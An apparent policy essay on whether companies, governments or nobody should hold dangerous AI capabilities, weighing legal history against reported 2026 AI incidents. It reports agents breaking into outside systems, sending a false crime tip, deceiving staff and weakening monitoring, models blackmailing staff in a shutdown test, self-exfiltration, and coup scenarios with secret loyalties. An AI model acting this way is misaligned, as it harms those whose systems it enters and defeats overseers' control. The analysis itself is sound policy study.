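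*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought, describes a worse possibility. Even a dictator now needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, some of whom may refuse an order, but the AI systems that could replace them might all be loyal to one person. The report considers heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies likely to attempt a coup this way. It assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in weapons development, planning and hacking, so it concerns future systems, not the models of 2026. But the case for state control rests on the same kind of forecast, and someone who expects AI to rival the army should also expect it to make the army's commander much harder to remove.

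Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration in 2025, argues in Hyperdimensional's *Clawed* that "democratic" control and governmental control differ, and that the gap between them has widened. Wiblin cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans preferred, by almost two to one, letting AI companies limit how the armed forces use their products to letting the armed forces use them as they choose. The poll doesn't give companies any authority, but it makes it harder to claim that the Pentagon speaks for the public on this question merely because the president won an election.

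### A product that everyone buys

Patel thinks AI is more like industrialisation, which affects every trade, than like a nuclear bomb, which does one thing. Factories eventually made chemical weapons and bombers, and free societies responded by banning or regulating particular weapons, not by giving the state control of every factory. He would likewise ban destructive uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, and pass laws against governments using it for mass surveillance.

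The comparison is a useful check on Thompson's reasoning, which would otherwise have let a nineteenth-century government seize any steelworks it liked. But Patel's remedy relies on banning uses, and the case for possession rules is that such bans fail when the harm is too great to repair and the threat of punishment deters too few people. A model that can attack computers can do so as soon as someone gives it the task, whereas a steelworks needs years and thousands of workers to equip an artillery force.

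Thompson himself sees a practical obstacle to treating AI like the bomb. According to TBPN Digest, he says the Manhattan Project was a government programme from the start, whereas AI needs hundreds of billions of dollars of investment a year, which companies can sustain only by selling to everyone. He compares AI with the early chip industry. Robert Noyce, a founder of Intel, was willing to sell to the government but would not design chips only for it, because the commercial market alone was large enough to pay for better ones.

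If this is right, a state that took over a frontier developer and closed it to ordinary customers would have to replace the lost revenue with taxes or fall behind. If it kept selling to them, it would run a business that handles the private documents of much of the economy, which again raises the worry about surveillance. Foreign customers might leave in either case. Ball argues that even the threat of blacklisting Anthropic made American AI a riskier purchase for companies and governments abroad.

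Ball also objects on grounds of property rights. He says what happened to Anthropic is no different in principle from the military asking Google for everyone's search history, offering to pay, and threatening to blacklist the company if it refused. Property rights do have exceptions for dangerous things such as plutonium, but Congress made the plutonium exception by statute.

### One agency or several firms

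Moving every frontier model into one state agency would leave fewer holders to watch and fewer places to steal a model from. It would also give whoever controls the agency control of all the models. *AI-Enabled Coups* judges the danger of a coup significantly higher if there is only one leading project. It advises governments to avoid centralisation unless they need it to reduce other risks, to buy military AI from several independent suppliers, and to make sure no single person can direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup.

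Several firms are a better check than one agency only if each can see what the others are doing and a public authority can see them all. The report finds a serious risk even when several companies are equally capable, because an executive could still use his position to seize power. Patel, who favours competition, admits that it would not stop a surveillance state. If every leading company refused to help, the government could wait about a year and use a freely available model good enough to monitor cameras.

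Thompson would go further and spread the technology as widely as possible. He argues that if only closed systems existed, their owners would have unimaginable power, and that the best defence against AI will be more AI. But attackers can use published weights too. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* points out that a developer may train its model not to hack, but anybody can download the weights and retrain the model to "hack all day long". Smith imagines a furious teenager whose AI agent designs a lethal virus and orders a sample from a laboratory. No such case has occurred, and an agent might well fail at the biology. Still, each new holder reduces the risk of a single tyrant while increasing the risk of a lone attacker, and there is no reason to think the safest number of holders is the same for every capability.

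The abilities that the cyber tests of 2026 measured seem better left to a few supervised firms than opened to everyone or reserved for the state. A model that can take over a weakly defended network is too dangerous to give to everyone, but it does not seem powerful enough to justify a state monopoly like the one on armies.

### Why accountability does not require ownership

Under the argument from accountability, a company may not hold a dangerous capability *on its own terms*. It could still hold one on terms that a public authority sets and can enforce, as companies do with nuclear fuel.

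The need for oversight justifies public ownership only if nothing short of ownership would give the public effective control. This might be true of a capability so powerful that its holder could ignore the regulator. But a company with a system that could defeat the army could ignore an order to hand it over as easily as a fine. The state would have to act earlier, while the company was still weak enough to obey, and at that stage a licence with inspectors on site might work as well as ownership.

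Public ownership would not settle who controls the system, either, because someone in the agency has to give it instructions. If voters can't find out what that person is doing, the system fails the accountability test even though the public owns it. The second premise therefore counts against some kinds of state control as well as against private control.

The argument also does not establish that the state may use whatever it may regulate. A state can forbid a company to use its model for cyberattacks without gaining the right to carry out such attacks itself. Wiblin, who has long called for more government oversight, rejects the charge that opposing the Pentagon made him a hypocrite. He says a person can want the fire chief to have the power to close streets and still object when the chief closes them to collect bribes.

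Ball accepts much of the government's complaint. Military suppliers often restrict the use of their products, as when a manufacturer certifies a jet only up to a certain altitude. But he sees a difference between saying that a jet is not safe above that altitude and telling the air force that it may not fly there. He thinks the military should probably refuse terms of the second kind, and that private firms should probably not propose them. He proposed that the Pentagon cancel the contract. Patel says that he, too, would have refused the deal in the defence secretary's place, because no army can give a supplier a kill switch on equipment it relies on.

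Both men can hold this view and still oppose nationalisation. Ball would supervise AI companies as governments supervise banks, examining the whole firm instead of approving each product, according to TBPN Digest's *Dean Ball* (2026), a summary of another interview. He fears that state ownership would eventually lead to tyranny. Even Thompson is not enthusiastic about a state takeover. He wants Anthropic to survive, and asks for new surveillance laws and stronger oversight. In September 2026, Thompson's newsletter dismissed Amodei's proposal to slow frontier development as unrealistic and "mostly geared to political control of AI", according to Society Speaks' *Pacing the Frontier, AI’s Digital Limits, AI Commissars*.

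Patel is the hardest of them to satisfy, because he distrusts oversight as well. He argues that a regulator with power over "catastrophic risk" or "autonomy risk" could make those words mean whatever the government wanted. A model that criticises the president's tariffs might count as manipulative, and one that refuses to help with surveillance might count as a threat to national security. He admits that some regulation is probably inevitable and that he does not know how to design it safely. His objection is strongest against broad powers with vague triggers and much weaker against a rule that a company must guard its weights or report a break-in within 15 days, because a court can check whether the company complied.

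### The case that nobody should hold it

Torenberg says the only remaining choice is whom to trust. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for many years that a machine much more intelligent than humanity would probably kill everyone, rejects that choice in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He argues that nobody knows how to control such a machine, and that engineers usually learn by failing and trying again, which they could not do if the first failure were fatal. If he is right, a government would be no better placed than a company, even if its officials answered to voters, because nobody would be alive to vote them out.

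Yudkowsky therefore wants a law against increasing AI capabilities further. The expensive specialised chips that train and run large models would go into a limited number of data centres, which could use them only under international supervision. The ban would have to apply everywhere, because a superintelligence built in Iceland would be as dangerous to an American as one built in California. He sorts products by whom they endanger. If a product can hurt only customers who knowingly accept the risk, he would usually leave the decision to them and the seller. If it can hurt bystanders, as cigarette smoke does, cities or countries can each make their own rules. He thinks aLproduct that can kill people on the other side of the planet needs a treaty.

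Yudkowsky says openly that such a law would rest on force. Much of his essay, written after somebody threw a petrol bomb at the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explains why this differs from violence in the ordinary sense. In a well-functioning state, he argues, official force is predictable and avoidable. People who pay their taxes can be sure that no one will arrest them for not paying. That certainty requires force to come only from a few licensed sources, such as a country, a state and a city, whose rules an ordinary person can learn. If any neighbour might use force for reasons of his own, nobody could learn all the rules or stay safe by following them. Yudkowsky grants that predictable laws can still be very unjust.

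Predictability also has practical value, because a company that knows it will lose its data centre if it breaks the ban has good reason to obey, and the authorities may never have to act. An attack on one executive has no comparable effect, since someone else takes his job, and if his company fails, its rivals buy the chips. Yudkowsky adds that shutting down 5 per cent of AI research would only delay everyone's death slightly, not save 5 per cent of humanity.

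A country that misreads another's threat can end up at war. Yudkowsky cites one historical view that Hitler invaded Poland partly because he took Britain's diplomatic language for weakness. Yudkowsky therefore wants the signatories to say in advance that they would destroy an illegal data centre with conventional weapons if diplomacy failed, even in a nuclear-armed country such as North Korea. He doubts that North Korea would respond with its nuclear weapons. The plan depends on his being right about that, and on the great powers being frightened enough to make the threat believable.

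One reader commented under the essay that state force is not the same as predictable force. In the English Civil War, Parliament fought Charles I because the king was breaking the accepted rules, and modern governments also make exceptions for themselves. The criticism is fair, though Yudkowsky was describing an ideal state and said that not all countries live up to it. His test of predictability can also be applied to governments. A limit on the number of chips in an unsupervised building is fairly predictable, but a power to ban "manipulative" models, of the kind Patel fears, is not.

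The main disagreement is over how great the danger is. People who think engineers will learn to control much more capable systems, one generation at a time, will think the ban needlessly gives up new medicines. The quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon will seem almost irrelevant to anyone who shares Yudkowsky's view.

Yudkowsky's ban would stop the next models but would not settle who may hold the present ones. He says Anthropic's Mythos could theoretically have done as much harm as a state, for instance by taking down the US power grid. This claim goes well beyond what the AI Security Institute's tests on small, undefended networks could establish. But if he is even partly right, someone has to hold Mythos in the meantime, and the arguments about companies and states apply to whoever does.

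### Three senses in which an AI might be the holder

People sometimes speak of the AI itself as having dangerous power. They may mean any of three things.

People who say that the AI itself holds a dangerous capability may mean that the model has the ability to cause harm, in the sense that a parked lorry has the ability to crush someone. But the company decides whether to run the model and for whom, so the company holds the capability.

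People who say the AI itself holds a dangerous capability may mean that an agent, a model that can take actions on a computer, uses it without anyone's instruction, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. No person chose that use, but people had started the agents and could stop them once they noticed, so the loss of human control was temporary. How long such a loss lasts depends on how closely the company monitors its agents.

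People who say that the AI itself holds a dangerous capability may also mean that no human can recall the system. Suppose an agent copied its weights to computers that its developer did not control, and could pay to keep them running. It would then fully hold the capability, because it could decide whether to use it and nobody could overrule that decision. Chronicles' *Trump, Anthropic, and What We Should Fear from AI* argues that once a superintelligence exists, the old choice of "State or Market" will no longer matter. That is plausible for a system that nobody can recall, but the choice is still worth arguing about now, because companies and governments will decide whether anyone builds such a system.

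Published weights are a different case. A developer can't recall them either, but the people who downloaded them decide what their copies do.

It can also be hard to tell who the holder is. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how a chief executive might secretly have his company's AI systems build the next generation to be loyal to him, and how each generation might pass that loyalty on to the next. An army that bought robots running on these systems would believe it controlled them until they obeyed him instead. Researchers have already built small demonstration models that hide a goal until they can act on it. The report adds that the plotter could also be wrong about who controls the systems. If they had goals of their own, his coup might succeed for a time before they took power from him.

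The accountability argument applies at least as strongly against an AI holder as against a company. Voters can't dismiss Amodei, but Congress can regulate his company, and a court can order him to appear. By definition, nobody can recall an AI that holds the capability itself.

### Whom can the law deter?

Punishment prevents harm only if those it threatens understand the threat, have something to lose, can change their behavior in response, and are within a court's reach. A company meets all these conditions. Its managers can understand the threat, it has assets to lose, and it can change its procedures.

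An AI agent has no bank account from which a court could collect damages, and it cannot be imprisoned. A court could order the company to delete the model, but that threat probably would not make the model behave better. In an essay that Smith quotes, Amodei reports a laboratory experiment in which Anthropic told its model Claude that it was about to be shut down. Claude sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled its shutdown button, and other developers' models often did the same. Although these situations were artificial, they suggest that a threat of deletion might make a model resist rather than obey. Deletion would also be more like a product recall than a punishment, since the same weights may be running in thousands of copies at once.

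Legislators could let AI systems own property so that they have something to lose. But a system with its own money could pay for its own computers, which would bring it closer to the point where nobody could recall it.

Damages also have to compensate the victim. For that reason alone, there must be a person or company that the law can hold responsible for what an AI agent does.

A California statute known as AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The injured person must still prove whatever the claim requires, such as carelessness or a defective product. The defendant may still argue that it did not cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that somebody else was partly to blame.

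The statute is useful even if it changes very little about how courts rule. Courts already hold people responsible for animals and machines that they fail to control, and might have rejected the autonomy defence anyway. But with a clear rule, victims do not have to pay to litigate the question, and companies know in advance that greater autonomy will not reduce their liability.

A more serious objection is that a company that can't say "the agent did it" may instead argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. Developers have some evidence for this, since new abilities do appear in models unexpectedly. The argument will become less convincing with each incident that a developer makes public. After the break-in at Hugging Face, a company would struggle to persuade a jury that no one could imagine an agent attacking a system without being told to.

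Others make the opposite objection, that the rule is unfair to a small business that used a well-known model carefully and could not have inspected it. The business can still show that it took reasonable care, or blame the developer. But the statute cannot ensure that anyone is able to pay for a catastrophe. It also comes too late for a system that has already escaped, because suing the developer would not bring the system back.

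### Building agents to obey the law

A developer could instead try to build agents that refuse to break the law, whatever their users want. Legal scholars call this law-following AI. The agent would obey because its developer had trained it to, so the approach does not depend on deterrence.

*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that the machines that replace soldiers and officials refuse illegal orders, mainly as a substitute for the human conscience that can lead people to refuse them. The report asks developers to include this rule in their contracts with governments and in the documents that set out how a model should behave. It also asks them to train the systems that help with AI research to refuse to insert secret loyalties or bypass security.

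The report's own scenarios show how the rule could fail. In one, a company trains its engineering system to follow any legal instruction, and managers reject further ethical limits because these would slow the work. The system then carries out unethical but legal instructions, including some that could later make a coup possible. In another, a military trains its robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without saying which comes first. When the two conflict, the robots sometimes follow the illegal order. In a third, a popular president demands that government systems put his directives first, with only minimal checks on legality.

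These are failures to specify or enforce the rule, and careful drafting could prevent some of them. It is harder to decide whose reading of the law the agent should follow. An agent that accepted the government's interpretation would have helped collect the phone records. One that formed its own view might refuse a lawful order because it had misread a statute, or might have to choose between the laws of two countries. Many offences also depend on what a person intended or knew, and it is unclear how to apply that test to a model.

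Sometimes the law itself is the problem. Patel's examples of people who prevented disaster by disobeying include Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who broke protocol when he judged a missile warning to be false, and the East German guards who did not shoot at the crowds in 1989. East German law allowed guards to fire on people who were fleeing, so an agent built to follow that law might have fired.

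Patel would therefore like AI systems to have a robust morality of their own, with different companies offering different versions for users to choose from. He thinks it would be very dangerous for the government to dictate those values, but he also acknowledges that "one person's virtue is another person's misalignment". A model that may refuse orders on moral grounds has a veto over the people who use it, and if an army depended on one such model, the developer's choice of values would affect every operation. Luckey's question about who regulates the military would then apply to the people who train the model, even if the company had signed a contract with no restrictions. An advantage of having AI systems obey the law is that a legislature can change the law openly and for everyone.

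Neither kind of training is permanent. Anyone with the weights can retrain the model to ignore the law, and an inspector may not be able to tell a model that obeys the law from one that behaves well only during tests. Developers would also have to do this training before releasing an agent, and a company in a hurry might skip it. If a state wanted every agent to obey the law, it would have to require the training and check it before the agent had done anything wrong.

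## Does law only follow harm?

To require such training and check it in advance, a legislature would have to act before anything had gone badly wrong. But many people say that law only follows harm, and they may mean any of three things.

Some people who say that law only follows harm mean that it always has. Others predict that legislatures won't act until harm occurs, and others think law *ought* to wait until then. History can't settle that moral question, because even if every safety law had followed a death, that might only show that legislators are slow.

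A single law passed before any harm occurred disproves the historical claim. The prediction is harder to test, because legislatures could make a few exceptions and still nearly always wait for harm. The evidence is also biased towards laws that followed harm. After a boiler explosion, there is a date, a list of the dead and a law that people remember as the response, whereas when a rule prevents an explosion, nobody can be sure there would have been one.

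A law passed in response to one harm can still apply before the next one occurs. If a town requires railings on bridges after someone falls to their death, the requirement is a pre-harm rule because it applies before anyone else falls. Similarly, a law passed after a minor break-in may still come before the catastrophe its sponsors fear.

### Five conditions for controlling a technology

Another reader who replied to Yudkowsky's essay on banning further AI progress argued that states have historically demanded much stronger evidence before they control a dangerous technology. The reader listed five conditions for such control:

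1. Demonstrated danger. The technology has clearly shown how much damage it can do, as the atomic bomb did in 1945.
2. Brinkmanship. States have come close to disaster by threatening one another with it, as in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962.
3. Public horror. A particular use has appalled people, as Iraq's gas attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja did in 1988.
4. No way to win. Governments have stopped believing that they can win a race for it.
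5. Limited controls. The rules cover the dangerous steps, such as enriching uranium, and leave ordinary uses alone.

The reader thought AI did not yet meet any of the first four, and that campaigners were ignoring the last by asking for a general pause.

The historical examples are weaker than they look. The reader also cites the Montreal Protocol of 1987 as a response to demonstrated danger, but wrongly says that governments had unambiguous evidence that chemicals called HCFCs were destroying the ozone layer. The protocol first limited CFCs and halons. Governments added HCFCs, which industry was using as a substitute, in 1992. The evidence was also still in dispute. British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, but researchers disagreed about its cause until aircraft flew through it to take measurements. The research team announced its first results two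 weeks after governments signed the protocol.

The Cuban crisis probably helped produce the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed less than ten months later. But the three countries had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, and the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 had already banned nuclear explosions in Antarctica. Diplomats had also been working on a chemical weapons treaty for years before Halabja. The attack may have given them a reason to finish, as did the end of the Cold War.

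The reader credits John von Neumann with the doctrine of mutually assured destruction, which persuaded governments that nobody could win a nuclear war. Von Neumann died in 1957, and Robert McNamara made "assured destruction" American policy as defence secretary in the 1960s. The general point holds despite this mistake, since the two superpowers agreed to limit their missile defences in 1972. But many countries that could have built a bomb never tried, which is hard to explain if every government was racing until it saw that the race was hopeless.

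Nuclear controls also started out broad. In 1946 Congress put all the country's plutonium and enriched uranium under government ownership, and it relaxed the controls later.

These examples suggest that a frightening event makes agreement easier, but they don't show that agreement is impossible without one. Testing that would require a search for rules adopted without such an event, which this report does not include.

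### Boilers, meat and red flags

The best evidence for the sceptics comes from steamboats. On 25 April 1838 all four boilers of the *Moselle* exploded just after it left a landing in Cincinnati, and about 150 of its 260 to 280 passengers were dead or missing. In 1833 President Jackson had asked Congress to deal with steamboat accidents, but Congress did not pass its first safety act until 7 July 1838, ten weeks after the explosion.

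*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a note in the Washington University Law Review of July 2026, traces the steamboat act of 1838 and its two successors. The 1838 act required owners to have their boats inspected, but it did not define "safe" and left local judges to choose the inspectors. Most people who understood boilers also had money in the business, so some inspectors were poorly qualified.

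On 28 July 1852 the steamboat *Henry Clay* was wrecked near New York while racing another boat down the Hudson. It was carrying about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, and at least 70 people died. Thirty-three days later Congress passed a stricter act that specified the materials for boilers, required pressure tests and made pilots and engineers obtain licences, but did not forbid racing. A court later acquitted the surviving officers of manslaughter.

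The steamboat *Sultana* exploded near Memphis in April 1865, overloaded with Union soldiers on their way home from Confederate prison camps. Its boiler had been badly repaired, and the act of 1852 should have kept the boat off the river. More than 1,700 people probably died, the worst toll of any American maritime disaster. Yet Congress took almost six years to respond with the 1871 act that created a national Steamboat Inspection Service.

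Deaths clearly mattered, but the speed of the response did not depend on how many there were. According to the note, the *Henry Clay* may have attracted so much attention because it sank beside a large city, or because many of its victims were rich and prominent.

Its next examples are the two federal food and drug laws of 1906. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described the filth of Chicago's meatpacking plants, and Congress responded with the Meat Inspection Act, which sent federal inspectors into the plants. The big packers needed to win back customers, and they accepted inspection once Congress agreed to fund it. The Pure Food and Drug Act was weaker. It mainly required honest labels, and officials usually had to find a harmful product already on sale and prove the case against it.

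The note also warns against overreaction. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited steam vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required a person with a red flag to walk in front. Parliament kept the flag requirement until 1896, long after engineers had started building lighter and safer vehicles. Some fatal accidents had already happened when Parliament passed the law, though people often cite it as an example of regulating too early.

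The note concludes from these cases that rules for a new technology succeed only when they draw on technical expertise, put oversight in one central body, and can adapt as the technology changes. It applies this lesson to SB 1047, a California AI bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It faults the bill for covering only models that cost more than $100 million to train, because the price of a given amount of computing keeps falling.

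The conclusion is sensible, but "only when" is too strong. The 1871 act is the note's one clear success with steamboats, but the note does not compare deaths per passenger before and after it. Railways were taking over the steamboats' trade in the same period, which would have reduced the number of accidents anyway. The examples also conflict on how exact a law should be. Vague wording undermined the steamboat act of 1838. The red flag law failed because its wording was so exact that a light motor car had to go as slowly as a 14-ton traction engine. An agency with the power to revise the numbers could solve this problem, and the note recommends something similar. But all its cases began with accidents or a scandal, so we can't learn from them whether rules made before any harm do better or worse.

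### Two drug disasters

The weakness of the 1906 drug law led to deaths in 1937. The S. E. Massengill Company, a drug maker in Tennessee, wanted to sell an early antibacterial drug as a liquid, so it dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical closely related to antifreeze. The company checked the taste and appearance of its "Elixir Sulfanilamide" but not whether it was poisonous. More than 100 people died, many of them children.

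No law had required a safety test. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the bottles only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that they contained alcohol. The company paid a fine of about $26,000 for the false label, roughly $250 per death.

Congress had been considering a replacement for the 1906 act since 1933. The replacement it passed in June 1938 required a manufacturer to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the agency did not object within 60 days, the company could sell the drug.

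This fits the claim that legislatures wait for harm, since a reform that had stalled for years passed within months of the deaths. The events that followed are harder to classify.

In September 1960 the company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The application went to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the FDA the month before. She thought the evidence of safety was poor and told the company several times that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. Early in 1961 she read a report in a British medical journal that the drug might damage nerves, and asked whether it could also harm a fetus. In November, doctors in West Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. The German maker took it off the market, and Richardson-Merrell withdrew its American application in March 1962.

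Thalidomide is usually estimated to have injured more than 10,000 children worldwide. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, including some whose mothers had obtained the drug abroad. Others were exposed because the 1938 act let companies hand out unapproved drugs for trials with very little supervision, and Richardson-Merrell had sent about 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,000 doctors.

Congress passed the 1938 act only after the elixir disaster, but the act gave the FDA the power that Kelsey used to prevent most of the harm thalidomide would have done in the United States. The case therefore supports both the claim that law follows harm and the claim that law can prevent it. The act worked against a danger nobody had imagined in 1938 because it covered every new drug. If Congress had simply banned diethylene glycol in medicines, the FDA would have had no reason to look at thalidomide.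 This suggests that a legislature may need a shock before it regulates each kind of product, but doesn't need another for each way the product can cause harm.

Luck also played a part. A less stubborn reviewer might have let the 60 days run out, and the FDA did not know about the birth defects when it first refused approval. But the delay gave doctors in other countries time to discover the defects.

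Congress changed the law again in October 1962, requiring manufacturers to prove that a drug worked and to wait for the FDA's approval instead of treating its silence as permission. Most of thalidomide's victims were abroad this time, and much of the new law concerned a different problem. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the price and value of medicines since 1959, and his bill was in trouble until newspapers told Kelsey's story in July 1962 and alarmed the public. Requiring proof that a drug worked would not have kept thalidomide off the market, since it was quite an effective sedative.

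### Rules that came before any victims

In 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They feared that a harmless laboratory bacterium might pick up a gene that made it dangerous. Researchers met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to agree on precautions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines in June 1976, before the experiments had made anyone ill. The guidelines banned the riskiest experiments and required stricter containment for others the more dangerous they were.

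The guidelines bound only researchers whose institutions took NIH money. Members of Congress introduced bills to cover private laboratories, but none passed. In 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, enacted an ordinance that applied the guidelines to every laboratory within its borders. The case therefore refutes the claim that rules always follow harm, but gives only slight support to the idea that a national legislature will act before harm occurs. It also doesn't prove that the guidelines prevented any harm. NIH relaxed them within a few years as experiments went ahead without accidents, and the danger may never have existed.

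International law provides a clearer case. By the 1990s armies were developing portable lasers that could permanently blind enemy soldiers, and a Chinese company was offering one for export. In October 1995 governments meeting in Vienna adopted a protocol that bans using lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, or supplying them to anyone. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which had campaigned for the ban, described it as the first since 1868 on a weapon of military interest before its use in battle. People knew what such a weapon would do without an attack like the one on Halabja, because laboratory accidents and eye surgery had already shown how a laser damages the retina.

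The protocol is narrow. It does not ban rangefinders and other military lasers that might blind someone by accident, and it does not forbid countries from owning blinding lasers. Armies had other ways to disable an enemy, so they gave up little by agreeing.

The early limits on CFCs are the best evidence against the prediction, because legislatures took part. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a theory that these gases, then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and break down the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. No one had yet measured any such loss. In 1975 Oregon's legislature voted to ban CFCs in spray cans. In 1977 Congress authorised federal limits on substances that might reasonably be expected to damage the ozone layer and endanger health. Federal agencies banned most CFC sprays in 1978, seven years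 before scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole.

Oregon's legislators acted in 1975 on a prediction from chemistry, which the sceptics say legislators will not do. One could object that their law still followed harm because the gases were already doing damage, but nobody had seen that damage.

CFCs were easy to remove from spray cans because other propellants were cheap and many customers had already stopped buying cans that used CFCs. Refrigerators were harder to change, and American rules on the remaining uses of CFCs stalled in the early 1980s.

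All these cases fit the reader's condition about limited controls fairly well. NIH restricted some experiments, the Vienna protocol banned one kind of laser, and Oregon restricted spray cans. None involved a demonstrated disaster or brinkmanship. By contrast, the rules that followed deaths imposed costs on entire industries by requiring every steamboat owner to pass an inspection or every drug company to submit evidence. Perhaps legislatures can act early when a rule is narrow and cheap, but need a disaster before they impose a broad and expensive one. A handful of cases can't establish this, but it is more plausible than the claim that legislatures never act early.

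### The AI laws that came first

Legislators passed several laws on frontier AI before the summer of 2026. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. California enacted SB 53 that September, and New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December. Illinois enacted its audit law in 2026, but the earlier laws support the argument without it.

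California enacted SB 53 before any AI model had killed 50 people or caused $1 billion of damage, the scale of harm the law addresses. In 2024 the legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. Governor Newsom vetoed it, but he agreed in his veto message that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

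Legislatures in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany have thus acted without waiting for harm. But their laws mostly require developers to assess and disclose risks, which fits the pattern of early rules being fairly cheap to obey. None of the American laws requires a company to get approval before releasing a model, whereas the 1962 drug law required it for medicines.

Congress had passed nothing comparable, but it did have a serious proposal, the FRONTIER Act. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) dates the bill to June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

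### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic disclosed breaches of its own during the summer. By September it had reported four incidents in which its Claude models reached other organisations' real systems, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

Lau, Frame and colleagues' *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* lists further disclosures made that month. Anthropic's agents had tried to apply for visas on a State Department website, sent a false tip about a homicide in Philadelphia, and avoided a fee for access to otherwise public Georgia voter data. OpenAI reported that some of its agents, while working on internal coding tasks, had tried to deceive staff and weaken the company's monitoring.

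The Australian case is the most useful test of the claim about law because the government responded to it in detail. In June, an OpenAI agent gathering public health statistics entered three government websites. It obtained private files containing general data about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records, according to *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, a report by the Czech public broadcaster ČT24.

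OpenAI did not notice the breach until August. It told the government in September, through a low-level public email inbox. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met Sam Altman a week earlier, when OpenAI had not yet formally told the government. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law and that the Australian Federal Police opened no investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach minor.

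The law firm Baker Botts noted in November, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), that the incidents disclosed so far had caused neither damage above $1 billion nor widespread deaths. The incidents did show that agents could enter systems without permission, and that the public might not learn of it for months.

### What followed, and what did not

Members of Congress reacted quickly. By 23 July, Baeza Garcia (2026) had reported on the shutdown bill in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed pausing advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. Crowell & Moring also list two bills, one in each chamber, that would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking.

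Congress had passed none of these bills by early December. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts in September to fast-track two AI safety bills. Congress passed a law 33 days after the *Henry Clay* sank, but more than four months after the attack on Hugging Face, which killed nobody, it still had not passed one.

The White House preferred voluntary measures. Besides the accord that six companies signed in September, three federal agencies published ten practices for handling incidents during training and testing. They advised developers to limit what agents can access and to prevent agents from reaching the systems that monitor them. *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a digest by the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, confirms that these practices are voluntary and adds that the White House's Super Intelligence Force asked companies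 to disclose incidents immediately. The Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, but it was enforcing existing consumer protection law. State attorneys general also went to court under existing law.

California came closest to a new binding rule. On 9 September Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which create state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. But legislators had introduced both in 2025, so the incidents can at most have helped the bills pass. In Virginia, Governor Abigail Spanberger ordered state officials to plan for AI-related cyberattacks. According to Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026), a state task force will ask AI companies for the confidential briefings they have given other regulators. Her directive doesn't require the companies to agree.

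Twenty other governments and the European Union made promises in September by adopting "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, 2026). Australia went further and was considering mandatory breach reports by 25 September, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). On 10 November Albanese announced that the government would require these reports and create a regulator. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) presented this as a response to the Medicare case.

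The Australian government has accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that these asked officials to *consider* reporting deadlines, and created no duty or start date. The government plans to introduce an AI bill containing the safety duties in 2027. Officials are also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent an AI system from breaking the law. Companies that report promptly may get some protection from penalties. This could matter a great deal, because a company that expects punishment for every disclosure has a reason to look less carefully for problems.

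If the bill passes, it will have come after a small harm but before any large one. Albanese described the task similarly, saying the law had to get ahead of a fast-changing world and in some cases catch up with it.

The companies changed their conduct faster than legislatures changed the law. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and said three days later that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. These steps were substantial but voluntary, so OpenAI could reverse them.

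### Why a scare is not enough

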